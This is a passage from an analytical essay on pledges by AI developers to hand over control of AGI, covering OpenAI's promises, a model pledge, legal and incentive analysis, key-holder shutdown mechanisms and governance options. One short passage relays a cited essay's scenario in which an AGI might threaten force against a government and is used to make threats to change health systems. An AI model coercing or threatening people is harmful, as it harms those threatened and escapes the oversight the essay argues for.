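An AGI hand-over looks much more like the atomic case in three ways. The developer would be giving up the most valuable thing it owned, its competitors would still be working on their own versions, and with no established recipient, control would go to people who had never run such a system. ICANN, by contrast, had been doing its job for well over a decade, so its staff carried on with the same work on 1 October.

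The naming system still offers a partial model for how to prepare. Like ICANN, AI developers are private organisations that could ask outsiders to write a plan. NTIA published its criteria first, ruled out certain recipients, and let future users draft the rules. It also kept its contract until the new powers over ICANN's board were ready. An AI company could ask for similar checks on a recipient before handing over control. The public would have good reason to want this, since a badly governed recipient could misuse AGI as easily as the developer could.

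NTIA could insist on this order because ICANN gained from the transfer and had no secret programme to protect. The problem in 1946 arose between competitors, and it would probably recur with AGI. A company might promise to give up control once inspectors had checked that its rivals were not about to overtake it. The rivals could answer that they would not open their laboratories while that company kept its lead. Companies could easily use such a dispute to postpone a promised handover of AGI indefinitely.

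Handing over control in smaller, matched steps might help. A State Department plan of December 1945 would have let each new stage begin before the previous one was finished, so each side could have given something up while still learning about the other. AI developers could similarly transfer authority over one data centre at a time as rivals admitted inspectors to theirs. Nobody tested this approach on the bomb, and each company would still worry about the last step, when it would have nothing left to withhold.

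In 2018 NTIA asked the public whether it should reverse the 2016 transfer and, if so, how, but it did not try to do so. To regain its old role under the American contract, it would have needed ICANN's agreement or a new law, and an open attempt might have driven other countries to set up their own naming system.

### Why a copied model changes the problem

The comparison with atomic energy fails most clearly because a model's weights are easy to copy. A country that gave up a bomb would have needed uranium, large plants and months of work to make another. Its scientists would have kept their knowledge, but the consultants' plan relied on the difficulty of using it secretly. An AI company could transfer a model's weights to a public body and keep an identical set on a few storage drives. It could announce in good faith that the hand-over was complete while one executive still had a copy.

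The root zone is a public file that anyone can copy, but a copy gives its owner no power because nearly all the world's computers use the official version. ICANN's authority depends on other people continuing to use its list. A copy of an AGI system would be useful to its owner even if nobody else recognised it, so whoever was given control of AGI could not rely on public acceptance to make the transfer effective.

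A recipient would therefore need control over things that are harder to hide. Running a very capable model for many users takes large numbers of specialised chips, buildings to hold them and a lot of electricity. Controlling these would resemble the Authority's control of uranium. Any uranium mine outside the Authority would have been illegal, so finding one would have been a clear warning. Finding chips would be a less clear warning, because thousands of companies use the same kinds for ordinary work. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were running, which is the kind of problem the consultants had hoped to avoid by giving the Authority the dangerous plants outright.

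Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, that knowledge of AI is more widespread than knowledge of the bomb was in the 1940s, and that it is harder to verify what developers are doing. A company could make cheating harder by recording every copy of the weights, splitting the decryption keys among several people, and letting outsiders watch it delete the remaining copies. These measures work best if they begin before anyone wants to cheat. If they start on the day of the hand-over, inspectors can count the copies the company shows them but can't establish how many it made earlier.

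## Pledges to hand over control of AGI

No frontier developer appears to have published a plan for when and to whom it would hand over control of AGI. OpenAI has come closest, with an idea for an elected board, a promise to help a rival and a contract with Microsoft. But it never created the elected board, its latest principles omit the promise, and the contract's AGI terms seem to have ended in April 2026. A company could write a much stronger pledge, but it would have little financial reason to keep it after building AGI. Supporters of a hand-over also disagree about who should receive control.

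### What OpenAI has promised

In 2016 Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He added that if he were not involved, he would want to know why the people in charge got to decide what happened to him. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, Marcus quoted this remark alongside OpenAI's May 2024 announcement of a safety committee and asked what had happened to the idea of including wide swaths of the world. In that remark, Altman did not specify who could vote, what the board would control or when it would start work.

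In 2023 he said that OpenAI's own board should, over time, "be democratised to include all of humanity", Analytics India Magazine reported. He also suggested to ABC that governments and international institutions write a document on what AI systems should and shouldn't do, for developers to follow. Developers would give up much less under this second proposal, because they would keep their systems. The New Atlantis doubted that even this would work, arguing that democratic bodies are slow and can't deliberate well about a technology they have not yet seen.

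OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, is more specific. It is separate from the legal charter that sets out a company's shares and directors' powers. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

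OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a rival fitted this description, and it could easily find fault with the rival's values. The Charter also gives no guidance on what to do if two rivals qualify at once. The pledge might make the race less hurried, but OpenAI's help would go to another developer, so the public would have no say over the winner's AGI.

The contract with Microsoft had the most developed trigger. From 2019 OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through several versions. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed that AGI would mean systems able to earn the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced two years later, an independent panel of experts would verify any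 declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI.

A verified claim of AGI would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI. The clause divided the proceeds of AGI between the two companies and gave no one else any control over it.

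Under the published terms, the panel could only check a claim that AGI had been built, not make one itself. That suited a contract in which OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft needed protection against a premature claim. A pledge to hand over AGI would reverse the incentive, because the company would have a reason not to admit it had built AGI. Outsiders would therefore need the power to declare that AGI had been built.

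OpenAI and Microsoft changed their deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026). The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. They are probably right, though the full contract is not public.

| Promise | Trigger | Recipient | What would move | Status |
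|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected governance board (2016) | None named | Representatives elected by much of the world | Unspecified authority over AI | Never created |
| Charter clause (2018) | A safety-minded rival comes close to AGI, typically with better-than-even odds within two years | The rival project | OpenAI's assistance | Still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but absent from its 2026 principles |
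| Microsoft terms (October 2025) | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | OpenAI | Research rights, cloud exclusivity and future revenue | Apparently replaced in April 2026 |

The day before the Microsoft announcement, OpenAI published new principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, pointed out that they no longer mention stepping aside for another project. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote instead that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and "not just" from AI laboratories. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

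*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, so the call carries some weight inside the company. But he and Altman do not propose handing OpenAI's systems over to this organisation.

### A model pledge

*Alignment is not enough*, an online essay, proposes a hand-over approved by outsiders. It describes an imaginary company, Onus, that has built an AGI that reliably does what Onus wants. The essay argues that Onus should control the AGI only for a transition period, because nobody elected the company's shareholders to represent humanity.

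The author also argues that planning can't wait until the AGI exists. Powerful governments would need a long time to agree on a legitimate recipient. Meanwhile, other companies, states and criminals would try to get hold of the AGI, and a rival might be only months behind. Onus could ask the AGI itself for a plan, but people would distrust it. The AGI might also have to threaten force to hold off a government during the deliberations, which would set a terrible precedent.

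The essay leaves the terms of the pledge open. A full version might read as follows:

1. An independent panel declares the trigger when it finds that any of the company's models, released or internal, can do most computer-based work as well as skilled people. The panel tests the models every three months, whenever the computing power used in training doubles, and whenever staff report a capability on an agreed list.
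2. The company gives control to the recipient that the pledge names. If the reviewer finds that body unfit, control goes to a named substitute.
3. Within 30 days the company transfers the model's weights and training code, the use of the computers that run it, and the authority to instruct it. Inspectors watch the company delete its own copies. Shareholders keep their claim on profits from uses that the recipient approves.
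4. Until the transfer is complete, the company trains no stronger model and starts no new use of the AGI. Two outside key holders must approve any change to the model's instructions.
5. An outside reviewer approves the whole plan before the company signs it and runs an unannounced drill every year. If the reviewer withdraws approval, the company stops training more capable models until it corrects the plan.
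6. The company can change the pledge only with the consent of the reviewer and the recipient, after a year's public notice. Nobody can change it while the panel is examining a possible trigger.
7. The recipient, the reviewer and the state's attorney general can each ask a court to order the transfer itself, and not merely compensation.

The three occasions for testing in the first clause come from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which proposed them for reports inside a government laboratory. It recommended setting the level that requires a report well below the level that requires a halt. The same margin would help here, because a panel that first hears of a model once it is already AGI would have no time to prepare the recipient.

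Authority to instruct an AGI may matter more than possession of its weights. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a developer must decide which constitution its AGI will follow, and that whoever can interpret or rewrite that constitution ultimately decides how the AGI behaves. A recipient that held the weights but had to ask the company's engineers to change the instructions would have very little control.

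Other companies would have to sign too. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so OpenAI could not give a recipient sole control of AGI before then unless Microsoft agreed to limit its licence. A developer that rents computers from a cloud provider would need that provider to promise to take orders from the recipient.

The strict rule on amendments addresses a weakness in OpenAI's principles. Altman promised only that the company would be "transparent about when, how, and why" the principles change, so OpenAI could drop any of them and still keep that promise by announcing it.

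### What directors can lawfully promise

The closest legal analysis, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), concerns profits rather than control. It proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The amount owed would depend on a company's annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

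In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion that year. They assume that the company has a 1% chance of such profits, would then owe the same amount every year, and discounts future costs at about 10% a year. On those assumptions they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (A rate of exactly 10% gives a figure nearer $1 billion, which doesn't affect the legal argument.)

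American courts let directors give away company money if the gift plausibly benefits the company, and they defer to directors on whether it does. They also judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That much pay would have been absurd if anyone had expected it, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them. A promise to donate a windfall could likewise be reasonable if the company makes it while a windfall is very unlikely.

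This argument would be weaker for a frontier developer in 2026. Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, so its directors would struggle to convince a judge that they considered AGI a remote possibility. The legal case for a pledge weakens as AGI appears closer and the pledge becomes more relevant.

A hand-over also takes more from a company than a donation does. Under the Windfall Clause, the company keeps its technology and at least half of each extra dollar. Handing over AGI could remove the asset the rest of the business depends on. Delaware requires a shareholder vote before a company sells or exchanges substantially all of its assets, and a court might apply the same rule to a hand-over. Getting shareholders' approval when the company makes the pledge would be safer than seeking it after the trigger, when their shares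 might be worth far more.

The pledge should also go into the company's legal charter. Otherwise a later board could argue that an ordinary contract took away its power to manage the company's most important asset. A public benefit corporation could go further and name the hand-over in its public purpose, so that its directors could defend the transfer as part of what the company exists to do.

O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted companies to owe small amounts before they reached windfall profits, to show that they meant to comply and to test whether the system worked. A company pledging to hand over AGI could similarly start by handing over control of a weaker model for a few months. The recipient would learn how to run it, and the public would see whether the company actually gave up control.

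### Why a company might sign and then refuse

A company that reaches AGI may not keep its pledge, even if the pledge is lawful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 1% chance of reaching AGI first and that control of AGI would be worth $5 trillion to it. The pledge then has an expected cost of $50 billion. If signing earns $60 billion worth of trust from customers, recruits and regulators, the company comes out $10 billion ahead. But if it does reach AGI first, keeping the pledge would cost it the full $5 trillion.

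If the company then builds AGI, keeping the pledge would cost it the full $5 trillion. If breaking the pledge carries a 10% chance of a $500 billion penalty, the expected penalty is only $50 billion. The company would already have received most of the goodwill, so it would gain about $4.95 trillion by breaking the pledge.

Larger fines help less than a better chance of compelling the transfer. Let *p* be the probability that a court or somebody else forces the company to hand over AGI after it refuses, and *F* the fine it must then pay as well. Complying costs $5 trillion, and refusing costs *p* × ($5 trillion + *F*). A company that cares only about money will comply if

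*F* > $5 trillion × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If *p* is 50%, the fine must exceed $5 trillion, which is more than any AI company is worth today. A fine of about $556 billion is enough if *p* is 90%, and about $51 billion is enough if *p* is 99%. This is why the model pledge lets a court order the transfer itself. However, a court order takes time, and a company with AGI might become much harder to compel during the case.

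On these figures, a company that intends to keep the pledge should sign in return for $60 billion of goodwill only if its chance of winning is below 1.2%. At a 20% chance, the pledge would cost it $1 trillion in expectation. A company with the same 20% chance that plans to refuse to hand over control would expect to lose only $10 billion, a fifth of the expected penalty, so it would still gain by signing. A leading developer's eagerness to sign would therefore reveal little about its intentions unless the pledge were hard to break.

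*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) reports a more hopeful result about donations. In its model of companies racing to build transformative AI, companies benefit from joining a Windfall Clause under many conditions. They join more often when the race is more dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw even after learning how capable their rivals are. This suggests that sharing the prize can make a race safer for all of them. But the companies decide whether to withdraw before any of them has won, and a Windfall Clause does not require the winner to give up control.

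Company leaders also care about things other than money, and some might hand over AGI because they had promised to or because they feared the responsibility. *Alignment is not enough* presents leaders with good intentions as a greater concern. In the essay's story, the head of Onus uses the AGI to develop treatments for the 100 deadliest diseases, then finds that health systems are slow to adopt them. She has the AGI devise a plan to change those systems, which involves a few minor threats. She then turns to inequality, and later to choosing political candidates. She has a good reason at every step, and each success makes it harder for her to accept that somebody else should decide.

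### How AI companies have kept earlier promises

AI companies have already dropped voluntary promises that became inconvenient. Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company then rewrote the policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

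That argument may well be right, and it could also be made against a hand-over. A company on the verge of AGI could say that giving up control would only help a reckless rival a few months behind. The model pledge partly addresses this by letting the recipient continue the work after a transfer. A pledge signed by all the leading developers would work better, because none of them could then point to a rival that hadn't signed.

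*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The researchers could score companies only on what they had disclosed, so a low mark may mean that a company kept its security measures private rather than that it had none. Outsiders who can't tell whether a company protects its weights would also be unable to tell whether it had kept a copy after handing them over.

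### Ways to make refusal harder

A company could address the incentive problem by transferring votes before AGI exists. It could issue a special class of shares that lets the recipient elect most of its directors, either immediately or once the panel declares that the trigger has been met. The founders would not have to cooperate when AGI arrives, because the charter would already set out who chooses the board. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation already hold such shares, which shows that investors will tolerate them.

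Immediate transfer is more reliable, but it requires founders to give up power over the whole business because of an event that may never happen. Votes that take effect at the trigger are easier to accept, but the founders could spend the years before it moving important assets into another company. Either way, a new board would depend on the existing staff to open the data centres and give it the passwords.

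The company could protect the models themselves by assigning ownership of all present and future ones to an irrevocable trust, which would license them back to the company until the trigger and then transfer them to the recipient. An executive who kept using the AGI after that would be misusing someone else's property, and the trustees would have a stronger claim in court than someone suing over a broken promise. As with Meta's Oversight Board, however, a trust protects only what the company has put into it. The assignment would have to cover each new model automatically from the first day of training, because otherwise the company could leave out the most important one.

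Shared technical control could work faster than a lawsuit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one method in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Several countries each receive a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only if enough messages arrive. If there were 12 countries and the data centres needed at least five messages, it would take eight countries withholding theirs to shut them down.

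Bostrom designed this mechanism to protect foreign investors if the US government tried to seize an AGI company. It would suit a hand-over equally well, with the reviewer and the recipient among the key holders. The key holders could stop a company from using AGI by switching off its computers, but they could not make it give them the weights. Engineers who had built the data centres might also find a way around the mechanism, or run a copy on chips that lacked it. A group of key holders would therefore have to inspect the hardware regularly, starting long before the trigger.

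Staff might also refuse to work for executives who broke the pledge, but that threat would weaken once AGI could do much of their work. They might instead side with the executives, as most of OpenAI's employees did when its board fired Sam Altman in 2023, and many would lose money if a hand-over cut the value of their shares. They may be more useful for telling the panel about unreported models, provided the pledge protects them from dismissal.

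These measures would work better together. Votes give the recipient lawful authority over the company, a trust gives it ownership of the models, and the keys limit what executives can do while they resist the handover. The company would have to put all of them in place while it still thought it was unlikely to need them, which is also when it would be most willing to sign.

### One government or several

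Forethought's note argues for governments over companies, although its author calls it work in progress and holds its conclusions weakly. It considers a scenario in which AI research speeds up so sharply that the first project to build AGI soon has superintelligence, and with it enough power to act as a world government. The author argues that this possibility makes some arrangements more attractive, but does not claim that they are best overall.

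In that scenario, company boards would hold political power, which nobody designed them for and they have never exercised. If the AGI obeyed the chief executive, that person would be close to a dictator. If it obeyed the company's governing bodies instead, the chief executive might outwit the board, reach a deal with the largest shareholders or ignore them all. Even if everyone followed the rules, those shareholders would have power over people who had never chosen them. Democracies have much more experience of restraining political power than companies do. Forethought also expects that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, in haste and without involving other countries.

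But Forethought concedes that a company is less likely than a state to become a world government, because the company's own government has more force, can monitor it and can step in. A national government that received AGI would have no such authority above it. Transferring AGI from an American company to the White House would therefore give control to a more legitimate institution but remove one of the main outside checks on whoever controls it.

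Secrecy could weaken the remaining checks. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after becoming president. An AGI project with military uses might be just as secret, and legislators and voters would find it hard to object to a project they did not know about.

Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, proposes ways to limit the danger. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what they may do. Staff could raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and somebody would have to resolve each complaint, not just record it. Separate teams would measure and manage risks. The project would also prepare for insiders'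 attempts to seize power. A company could make its hand-over conditional on such a law, since a recipient that accepted the board in advance would be safer than one that promised to create it later.

Forethought prefers a group of democracies to a single state, because the other members could resist if one government turned authoritarian. It argues that most of the gain comes from moving away from rule by one person. Going from one person to 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to the whole world multiplies it only by about ten. But a group of democracies would still leave billions of people unrepresented, and their interests may differ from those of the richest democracies.

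The group would have fixed voting shares, weighted roughly towards larger countries. If the shares changed with population, a government could use AGI to create millions of new citizens, perhaps digital ones, and outvote the other members. The group's founding agreement would expire after some years so that members could design a better one once they knew more. Countries outside the group would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their independence, which might dissuade them from stealing the model or attacking the project.

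*Alignment is not enough* suggests a council of major states, including rivals such as the United States and China. Each member would hold part of a secret key, and the AGI would run only for purposes on which they all agreed. The author expects members to agree easily on cancer research but to reject most military uses. Requiring unanimity would make it very difficult for one member to misuse the AGI, but any member could also block a use that the others urgently needed, such as defence against another AI system.

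No such council exists, and the failure of the 1946 talks on atomic energy suggests that rivals would struggle to create one. Bostrom adds that an international project might develop AI too slowly to compete, and that a staff drawn from nearly 200 countries would make spying very hard to prevent. Spying would be easier to prevent if the council controlled the permissions and keys but left daily operation to a vetted team.

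### Bostrom's alternative of dispersed shareholders

Bostrom would avoid a dramatic hand-over by spreading ownership before AGI arrives. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies build AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government regulates the companies and can block dangerous products, but it promises not to nationalise them or force foreign owners to sell. Measures such as treaties and data centres in several countries would back up that promise.

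He gives three reasons. Property law is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. Share ownership gives influential people a reason to defend the company against seizure, and gives foreign rivals less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The model is also close to how the industry already works, so it could start immediately.

Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. An American national project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none.

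The comparison is useful against the claim that a national project would obviously represent more people, but it measures ownership, and control of a company depends on votes. Bostrom's example includes shares with one, ten and 1,000 votes, and he suggests giving some of the 1,000-vote shares to founders. One million of these would outweigh 999 million one-vote shares. He says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but he noted in 2025 that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta even though both trade publicly. Large asset managers would also cast many of the remaining votes, since three already control about a quarter of the votes in big American companies.

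Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have little influence per person, but asks whether they would have more under any realistic alternative. Governments and charities could buy shares for them. He would also like organisations that serve all of humanity to own a significant part of the company. A developer could go further by giving such an organisation a block of voting shares, which would make Bostrom's model more like an early hand-over.

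However, shareholders are poorly placed to control daily decisions. They vote a few times a year, mostly on directors and other corporate matters, and most of them would know nothing about a secret AI model. Bostrom himself thinks that if AI advances very quickly, much will depend on the judgement of whoever holds the key positions. His governance model could make seizure by a government less likely, but it leaves the company's executives in charge of the AGI unless the shareholders can organise against them.

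### If the recipient abuses control

Too strict a pledge could force the company to give AGI to a government that has become a dictatorship since the company signed. But if the company may refuse whenever it distrusts the recipient, it can always find a reason to do so. Under the model pledge, the outside reviewer decides whether the company may refuse, and would need clear grounds, such as the recipient having cancelled elections, dismissed its own oversight board or shut out inspectors.

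The recipient's powers could also be narrower than the company's were. One body could approve uses of the AGI while another runs the computers, and neither would need the power to rewrite the model's instructions on its own. Independent key holders could stop the system if the recipient broke the terms. Forethought's expiry date would also help, but only if the keys stopped working on that date, since a government with AGI might ignore a deadline that wasn't technically enforced.

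A reviewer with this much authority would become a target for bribes and threats. Several institutions in different countries could share the role, with a supermajority required to declare a recipient unfit. The company would keep AGI during a dispute, so it would benefit from prolonging one. The pledge should therefore allow only a short suspension of the handover, perhaps two weeks, with the AGI switched off. If the reviewers still objected to the original recipient at the end of that period, control would pass to the substitute.
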